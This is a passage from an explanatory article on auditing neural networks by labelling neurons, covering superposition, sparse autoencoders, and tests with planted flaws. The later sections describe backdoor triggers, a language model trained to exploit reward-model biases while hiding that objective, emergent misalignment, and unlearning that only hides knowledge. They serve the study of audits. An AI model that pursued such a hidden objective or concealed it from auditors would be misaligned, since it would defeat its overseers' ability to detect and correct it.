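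To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models answered questions with false premises, such as one about cats' feathers, accepted false information in the prompt, abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. But they describe no control with random neurons for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the selected neurons.

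The detection test's comparison with random neurons also has a weakness, because the best ten neurons would beat a random ten even if thousands carried some information about false answers. It would be better to exclude the selected neurons, run the selection again, and see how well the second-best set detects false answers.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They too could predict false answers from a few neurons. But they suspected the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary, because of how an L1 penalty treats neurons that behave alike.

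Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. It can put all the weight on A, or 0.5 on each, and the predictions are identical. The L1 penalty is also the same, because |1| + |0| = |0.5| + |0.5|. If B is almost identical to A, a tiny advantage in the training sample can lead the L1 classifier to put all the weight on A. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is lower when the weight is split, since 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². If the two penalties give the most weight to different neurons, those neurons probably have close substitutes.

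Cavus and colleagues checked this in Gemma with three sets of questions. They counted how many selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some unselected neuron. They also repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data, and compared it with the top neurons under an L2 penalty:

| Questions | Selected neurons | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Share also at the top with L2 |
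|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a strongly correlated counterpart. The overlap is the average IoU of two selections, so 0.47 means that two sets of ten share about six neurons. That is far more than expected by chance among 348,160 neurons, but about four in ten would change with a different sample of questions.

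Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so they are not necessarily interchangeable. The overlap figures are therefore more direct evidence than the count of 19 that the choice of neurons was arbitrary. Together with the L2 comparison, the overlap figures make a convincing case that the selected neurons are a sample from a larger group that carries the same information.

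The evidence that these neurons affect behaviour is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Switching off nine of them in Gemma lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a statistically significant drop. The paper says that switching off random neurons from the same layers does not reproduce this drop, but it reports an accuracy of 48.2 percent for that control, so more than half of the drop seems to occur there too. The significance test compares the model without the nine neurons to the original model, rather than to the random control. In MedGemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points, while switching off random ones apparently raised it by 1.8.

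Another strange result is that switching off "hallucination neurons" made the answers less accurate. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model that admitted ignorance more often would have lost points. This explanation would fit the idea that the neurons encode compliance. But doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, so perhaps any disturbance lowers it. The researchers did not test whether the changes damaged the models' general abilities, which they call the most important next check.

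Whether the neurons generalise depends on how different the new questions are. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons separately for six kinds of task in five models. The average AUC for recognising wrong answers, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.783 on the kind of task used to select the neurons and 0.563 on the others. But their tasks included finding security flaws in code and judging the mood of financial news, and they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, even though misjudging mood is a different kind of error from inventing a fact.

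Transfer between sets of factual questions was better but uneven. In Gemma, neurons selected on general knowledge detected false biomedical answers with an AUC of 0.868, while those selected on biomedical questions had an AUC of only 0.626 on general knowledge. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

An auditor who ablated the selected neurons and found that the model still hallucinated would have learned little, because the neurons that substitute for them would still be active. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 is a promising place to start a better test, because it was selected for general knowledge and biomedical questions in Gemma and again for biomedical questions in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues did not ablate it on its own. The test would ablate it alone and then together with the neurons most closely correlated with it, compare both results with those from ablating random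 sets of neurons in the same layers, and count refusals separately from false answers.

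## Whether single neurons are the right thing to label

Labelling a neuron assumes that it has a function someone can describe. A short label for a polysemantic neuron will probably leave out part of what it does, as when MILAN missed the cupcakes. A network might also spread a concept like "hospital" over many neurons, in which case the label may not fit any one of them. These two problems prompted much of the field's move to sparse autoencoders, which several groups questioned in 2026.

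### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

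Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. Here is a version in which the concepts are evenly spaced around a circle:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Eye | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Lamp | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Heart | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Every concept has its own pattern across the neurons, so later layers can tell the concepts apart. But neuron A is positive for apples, dogs and hearts, so someone trying to label it would see an odd mixture.

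The scheme fails when concepts occur together. A dog and a heart add up to 0.62 on neuron A and 0 on neuron B, which looks like a faint apple. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Anthropic researchers had shown that training can produce superposition under this condition in very small networks, including one that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

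Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model has to predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct word. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two situations. The researchers also trained real models in which very few neurons could be active at once, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Evidence against superposition is therefore not enough to show that each neuron represents only one thing.

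Attempts to interpret neurons directly also went badly. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that a 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's project on GPT-2, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

### Labelling learned features instead

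A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts from the mixture. It approximates x, the list of a layer's activations, as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i.

Each direction d_i has one number per neuron, so a feature can involve many neurons. The number f_i(x) is how active feature i is on this input, and b is a constant. Training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ Σ f_i(x),

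where f_i(x) is never negative. The first term keeps the approximation accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero on any given input. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would turn two muddled neurons into five clean features.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a 512-neuron layer of their model. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features.

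An auditor can collect exemplars for these features, label the features and search the labels, just as with neurons. But there may be far more features than neurons. At the 4.6 cents that Choi and colleagues paid per neuron, labelling 131,072 features would cost about $6,000, compared with $24 for the 512 neurons. The auditor also has to train the autoencoder or find one already trained for the same model.

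Counts of autoencoder features are also harder to interpret than counts of neurons. A larger autoencoder tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features labelled "text" depends partly on the autoencoder's size, which the auditor chooses, whereas the network's design fixes the number of neurons. Ablating a feature means subtracting f_i(x) d_i from the activations, which alters many neurons at once.

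The most serious problem for an audit is that the autoencoder leaves information out. Arora and colleagues point out that the reconstruction is imperfect and that nobody can interpret the remaining error. A rare feature that ends up in that error has no label, so no search will find it. The error can be large. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better.

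### The case for going back to neurons

Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. A layer's neurons produce activations, which a matrix then mixes to form the layer's output. Earlier researchers had compared autoencoder features with the individual numbers in that output, each of which is a mixture of neuron activations. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, they needed about 100 times fewer units to explain the same behaviour.

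They used the grammar task mentioned earlier. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers scored each neuron's influence on this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set all the others to their average activation. They measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none),

where m is the score of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, and the subscripts describe which neurons keep their real activations. With an improved way of scoring influence, about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. That is about 0.04 percent of the model's neurons, and autoencoder features did no better. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to trace one behaviour, but agreement between subject and verb is unusually regular, and a neuron can be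 important without being easy to describe.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's internal state at once about 1 percent of the time or less. The neuron that adds "John" is one example of a neuron with a simple contribution. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers, so an auditor can compare contribution labels across layers. But the 1 percent figure depends on the J-lens, which translates a neuron's output into words. If the lens misses a second concept, or if no word expresses it, the neuron will appear to add only one.

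In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that neurons might be cleaner than expected. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the internal state that all layers read from and write to, because the need for compression is greater there. In Llama-3.1-8B, that state has only 4,096 numbers, less than 1 percent of the number of neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, some concepts exist only as directions in the internal state, and an auditor might need an autoencoder or a similar tool to find them.

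Cammarata's October 2026 essay makes the boldest claim. It reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and gradually comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated things.

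*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, reports a more direct test of superposition in an image classifier. Cammarata shrank a layer involved in detecting curves from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons was readable and did a broader job, whereas superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts into each one. One neuron detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

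This test is weaker than it sounds, because superposition is supposed to occur when concepts are rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph. The network may also have dropped whatever didn't fit into 10 neurons. A better test would shrink a layer that handles many rare things, such as particular breeds or people, and check which of them the network can still recognise.

Tigges and colleagues provided more systematic evidence in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons (called experts). AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways:

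- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Replacing its strong activations with ones guessed from the description undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement can undo.
- **Writing.** A model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

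The simulation result is the most useful for an auditor because it connects the description to the model's behaviour. An auditor could use a description to predict when a neuron fires and still miss the differences in strength that affect later layers.

Tigges and colleagues also sorted each neuron's uses into "modes" by which other parts of the network it works with. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

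### What the figures depend on

The share of neurons with one job depends heavily on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Suppose it behaves as follows, with invented numbers:

| Minimum activation | Passages | About the Titanic | About any ship or voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
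| 8 | 100 | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 400 | 45% | 95% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 8% | 50% |

With a cutoff of 8, the neuron clearly has one job. With a cutoff of 4, it has one job only if "ships and voyages" counts as one thing. With a cutoff of 1, half the passages are about something else. Cammarata acknowledges this problem and says the 90 percent figure should not be taken as precise. But he is somewhat against using the same cutoff for every neuron, which makes the figure hard for others to reproduce.

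Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81 percent of neurons have two single-job poles, and many of those neurons have a different job for each sign. This isn't a problem for an auditor who labels the two signs separately, as Choi and colleagues did. But the 90 percent of poles can't be compared with the median score of 0 out of 14 that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023, because they studied a one-layer model whose neurons are never negative and used a different scale.

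Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model hardly uses them. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 percent. But Bushnaq's criticism of autoencoders also applies here. A small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability, especially in a model that already predicts well.

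inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the 7.8 percent also leaves something out. The model has one expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its activations. Counting that expert, they kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. Choosing the strongest activations from all the active neurons together brings the share needed for the same loss down to 12 percent, so the model is still fairly sparse.

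inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 neurons per token. Nobody could read 286,000 labels to explain one word. An auditor interested in a single behaviour needs far fewer, as the 200 neurons in the grammar task show, but has to find them first.

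The 95 percent accuracy in the detection test has the weakness already described for detection scores, because random text contains few near misses. One of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Suppose two flawed labels for this neuron were tested on 500 passages that activate it and 500 random ones. If 2 percent of the activating passages are about tornadoes, the label "Colorado" gets those 10 wrong and is 99 percent accurate. If 3 percent of the random passages mention an American state, the label "American states" gets those 15 wrong and is 98.5 percent accurate, assuming it happens to get the tornado passages right. The test would hardly penalise a label for missing a mode or for being much too broad. Including passages about Utah, or about storms in other places, would make the test stricter.

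### What the critics dispute

Much of the public criticism concerns Cammarata's essay, which appeared before the two technical studies. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions collected by MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable"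 too far.

Potts's first point was fair in October, because the essay presented its claim as a working hypothesis and its main figure came from preliminary audits. The November studies partly address that point by changing the models to test descriptions and contributions. His second point is still partly valid. Even if most neurons are readable, someone has to work out how thousands of them combine to produce an answer, and Newsroom America reports that Cammarata himself thinks it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

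Hilton's figure of 0.01 percent is probably so far below Cammarata's 90 percent because the two use different standards of understanding. Hilton's organisation wants to use a network's internals to predict its outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs, a goal set out in *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), which Hilton co-authored. That could help estimate how often a model does something catastrophic, even if it does so too rarely to show up in ordinary tests. A list of neuron labels is far from enough to make such predictions, so by this standard even 0.01 percent may be too high.

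Nanda's reaction also fits his team's goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and other members of the team wrote that they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. For researchers who no longer aim to understand whole networks, cleaner neurons are useful mainly if they help with a particular problem.

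Auditing is one such problem, and it requires much less than Hilton's standard. An auditor can find a neuron that responds to plasters in a melanoma classifier without understanding the rest of the network. Readable neurons don't amount to an understood model, as the critics rightly say, but they can still help an audit if their labels usually describe what they do when strongly active. The November results support the claim that labels usually do this, at least for the models tested. Neurons are also a practical place to start because, as Shone and Dunlap note, they need no additional training or labels.

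### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years researchers used it as an example of a network combining unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape.

According to Leiphone, the earlier reading could have gone wrong because researchers relied partly on images generated to activate the neuron. ImageNet has so many photographs of cats and dogs that the generated images picked up whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to stay closer to how real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what makes its activation most negative. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats activated it, while round faces,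 balls and wheels made its activation negative.

The flames and fireboats are good evidence for the new reading, because a detector of cats and cars would have no reason to respond to them. Still, a sufficiently abstract description can unite almost any two things, and people who look at a set of pictures for long enough will usually find something in common. The safest check is to choose new images on which the two readings disagree:

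| New image | If the neuron detects cat faces and car fronts | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A plain V on a white background | Little response | Strong response |
| A slice of pizza pointing down | Little response | Strong response |
| A cat's face edited to look round | Strong response | Weak or negative response |
| A car with a rounded front | Strong response | Weak or negative response |

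An inspector who saw only cats and cars would probably misjudge the neuron. If a search for "cat" had flagged it, the inspector might confirm the match, and the audit would count a V detector as a cat detector. An inspector looking for unexpected features might instead dismiss the neuron as an uninterpretable mixture. A second inspector would not necessarily catch the mistake, since both would see the same pictures and might think of the same familiar categories.

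A wrong label matters most when someone acts on it. Suppose an auditor labels a neuron in a melanoma classifier "plaster" because its 15 exemplars all show plasters, but the neuron responds to sharp, straight edges. Removing it would make the classifier ignore some plasters, but might also make the classifier worse at judging the border of a lesion, which is a legitimate sign of melanoma. Before removing the neuron, the auditor should test it on edges without plasters and on plasters with blurred edges.

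Some categories may not have a short description. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), again based on MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind. She had chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, by solving puzzles instead of reading explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts, though it was hard to tell how completely.

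An auditor could test a puzzling neuron with a prediction task like the one Borowski and colleagues gave their participants. If the inspectors predict its responses well but can't agree on a label, the neuron may respond consistently to something that no familiar word describes. The auditor should then record it as unnamed and keep its exemplars, so that it isn't left out of the audit just because a word search can't find it.

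## What these audits miss

Nobody knows how many faults an audit has missed in an ordinary network, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers therefore train a known fault, called a planted flaw, into a network and test whether auditors can find it. In language models, the auditors' success has depended heavily on whether they could search the training data.

### Triggers planted in an image classifier

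In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers, four of each of three kinds, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trigger makes the network give a particular wrong answer.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often these triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasting a smiley emoji into a photograph leads to "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
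| Style | Restyling a photograph to look like elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| Object | A fork in the photograph leads to "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

The researchers altered only 1 in 3,000 training images to plant a patch or style trigger. For an object trigger, they relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images without altering the images themselves. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so the triggers would have been hard to detect with a standard test.

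They then tested nine methods that produce images meant to show what leads the network to a given answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and no single method got people above 50 percent on average. A score of 50 percent would mean only about 43 percent of people had recognised the trigger, if the rest guessed at random (0.43 + 0.57/8 ≈ 0.50). No method worked for the style triggers.

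Two of the methods that Casper and colleagues tested resemble a neuron audit. The researchers ran ordinary photographs through the network and doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, one at a time. They then generated an image for each of the ten neurons whose doubling most increased the score of the wrong answer. People did worse with these images than with images generated for the wrong answer's output neuron. The researchers think that the network probably recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the ten neurons' images showed features that had little to do with the trigger.

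The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. A neuron that responds only to smiley emojis is almost inactive on ordinary photographs, so doubling its activation would change very little, and it would probably not have been among the ten. The experiment also used synthetic images without labels or photographs, although Borowski and colleagues had found photographs easier to interpret. The experiment is therefore more a warning about synthetic images of inner neurons than a test of labelled-neuron audits.

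Labels would probably have helped with some of the triggers. ImageNet photographs contain forks, so a labeller could correctly label a fork neuron, and an auditor who saw that the neuron counted toward "cicada" would be suspicious. But an ordinary collection of photographs is unlikely to contain pictures restyled as elephant skin, so a neuron's exemplars couldn't show that trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to any method that relies on a dataset.

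In other respects, the test was easier than a real audit. The researchers knew which of the 1,000 possible answers each trigger led to, and they gave people the right trigger as one of eight options. They also note that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave the model to four teams who did not know the objective. Three of the teams found it.

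Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI auditors on a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's objective is to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It first learned from invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper that lists 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

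The model's odd use of chocolate is only a symptom. To win, an auditor who notices it must also establish that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit documented errors in reward models.

Labelled internal features helped in earlier experiments with this model, but it is hard to tell how much of that help came from the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the invented documents that caused it. An AI auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an autoencoder may be little more than a complicated way to search the training data. A developer can search that data directly, and an outside auditor may not have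 it.

### Describing whole activations instead of neurons

A natural language autoencoder is meant to find such an objective in the model's activations, without the training data. It is the tool behind the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described at the start, and it consists of two language models that begin as copies of the audited one:

1. The verbaliser receives h, the vector of activations at one token in one layer, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
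2. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to reproduce the vector. Its attempt is ĥ.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors. The researchers measure success as

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of h),

which is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

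This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable. Some early versions wrote garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first finetuned both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which kept the later descriptions readable.

The descriptions still contain invented details. One description of a couplet about a rabbit included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about general themes are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and check important findings by other methods.

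Anthropic tested a natural language autoencoder by giving it to an agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that investigated the model with the hidden objective. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder but no training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connects those habits.

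The natural language autoencoder had also trained only on general text, but it started as a copy of the audited model and so contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. This is a fair advantage, since any developer can make such a copy. The choice of layer is more of a problem, because an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which one to use. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through named individual habits but not what connected them. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there.

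A win rate of 12 to 15 percent means the agent missed the objective at least 85 percent of the time. When it could search the pretraining documents, it often found the invented Oxford paper almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder didn't help further. The agent did worse when it could also search the data from later stages of training, because it spent most of its effort on that data.

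Neuron labels have an advantage in routine audits because a program writes them once and auditors can reuse them on any text. A natural language autoencoder writes a new description for every activation, which becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. The autoencoder can describe an idea that no single neuron represents, but it does not show which part of the vector the description came from, so the auditor has no neuron to switch off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that a model may be unable to put some information, such as a backdoor's trigger, into words.

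The tool has also helped explain a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the researchers searched the descriptions for language names, much as an auditor searches neuron labels. The language of the eventual answer appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to use it, and often before the text gave any plausible reason for it. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

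### Comparing a model with its original

A backdoor's trigger may never appear in the text that an auditor runs through a model, but the finetuning that planted the backdoor changed the model's weights. Shone and Dunlap therefore look for faults in the weights when they compare a finetuned model's neurons with the original's. Besides backdoors, they tested this on two other kinds of planted flaw:

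- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Subliminal learning**, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs although those outputs never mention it.

Subliminal learning is a good test of an audit that doesn't rely on training data, because searching the data for the trait would find nothing.

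Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions neurons already had. If so, labels written for the original model should still be roughly right for the finetuned one, and the auditor can focus on the neurons that changed most. This makes the method attractive when the audited model was adapted from a public one that the auditor can download.

However, planted flaws of this kind may be easier to find than real ones. Finetuning a model on narrow data leaves clear traces of the training objective in its activations, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removes them. Commercial finetuning usually uses much more varied data, so a comparison that works on a narrowly trained model might miss the same behaviour in a commercial one.

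The neurons also helped to check "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked the model questions would see lower scores and might conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Neurons may not be the best tool when an auditor already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on examples.

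### The same neuron on different text

Even a neuron that an auditor has labelled and inspected may do something else on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at which sentences most activated neurons in an older Google language model. For neuron 221, the answer depended on the collection they used:

| Collection | Sentences | What the strongest examples had in common |
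|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 58,645 | They begin with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

An auditor who used only the Quora questions would probably have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs", and inspecting the exemplars would have supported this label.

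Other neurons had the same problem as neuron 221. The researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets strongly activated a neuron and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 activating sets, but in only 4 of the 29 random ones. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how BERT arranges sentences. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, with one dimension per neuron. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction will often be neighbours and have something in common, even if the direction has no particular meaning. Another collection has different sentences at its edge, so a different pattern appears.

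To test how much the patterns depended on neurons, the researchers also looked at random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets of sentences for random directions, about the same share as for neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a meaningful function.

They also counted how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. The frequency rose or fell steadily for 27.0 percent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7 percent in the Wikipedia passages. Only 7.4 percent showed a steady trend in both, compared with about 6 percent expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated (0.270 × 0.227 ≈ 0.061). Some neurons do have a stable connection to a word, but a trend in one collection does little to predict a trend in the other.

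This problem may be smaller for the neurons in recent audits. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in BERT's final internal state, which combines contributions from every layer. Choi and colleagues labelled the units that make those contributions, and the 2026 studies suggest that such units are easier to describe. But the problem may not have gone away, because the labels still come from a limited sample of text.

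A more varied probing dataset should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one specific next word, using The Pile, a dataset made up of many smaller ones. The passages that activated each neuron most strongly always came from at least two of the smaller datasets, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still respond most strongly to only one kind of text, such as ordinary prose, which would mislead a researcher in the same way.

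Combining several kinds of text into one dataset can also hide what a neuron does on one of them. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 9 on song lyrics and 6 on job applications that mention a disability. If the dataset has enough lyrics, all 15 exemplars will be lyrics. An auditor of a recruitment tool should therefore collect a separate set of exemplars from job applications and label the neuron using both that set and the general one.

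### Rare, spread-out and moderate features

Some features are so rare that even a large and varied dataset won't contain them. If a backdoor's trigger appears in a fraction q of all passages, a random dataset of N passages contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If a trigger appears in one passage out of 10 million, a dataset of a million passages has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Even if the dataset includes it, the trigger might be in just one of a neuron's exemplars, and a labeller that looks for what most of them share would probably leave it out of the label. The auditor can write extra passages, but only for triggers they already suspect.

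A network can also spread a feature over many neurons, so that no single label describes it. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to that fact. This helps an auditor who reads a whole group of labels, but a search for the fact itself might find nothing. Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem with the model that had the hidden objective, because their features covered its behaviours but not the reason for them.

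Spreading a concept across many neurons also makes each neuron look less important. If 30 palm-tree neurons in the ox classifier each had 2 percent of the relevance for "ox", palm trees would account for 60 percent of it, but each neuron would fall below Dreyer and colleagues' cutoff of 2.8 percent. An auditor can reduce the risk of missing such a concept by adding up the relevance of neurons with similar labels before applying a cutoff.

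Other faults may appear only when a neuron is moderately active, and its exemplars don't show those activations. Tigges and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly. But they count any activation above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd as strong. In a dataset of 10 million tokens, that includes 300,000 tokens on the positive side alone. A labeller that reads 20 top passages, with one peak in each, sees about one in 15,000 of those tokens. A neuron could therefore respond to one thing in its exemplars and to something else on most of the tokens where it has most of its influence.

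People can also manipulate exemplars and visualisations to hide what a network has learned, so an auditor should be more cautious when the developer has a reason to conceal a fault.

### What it means to find nothing

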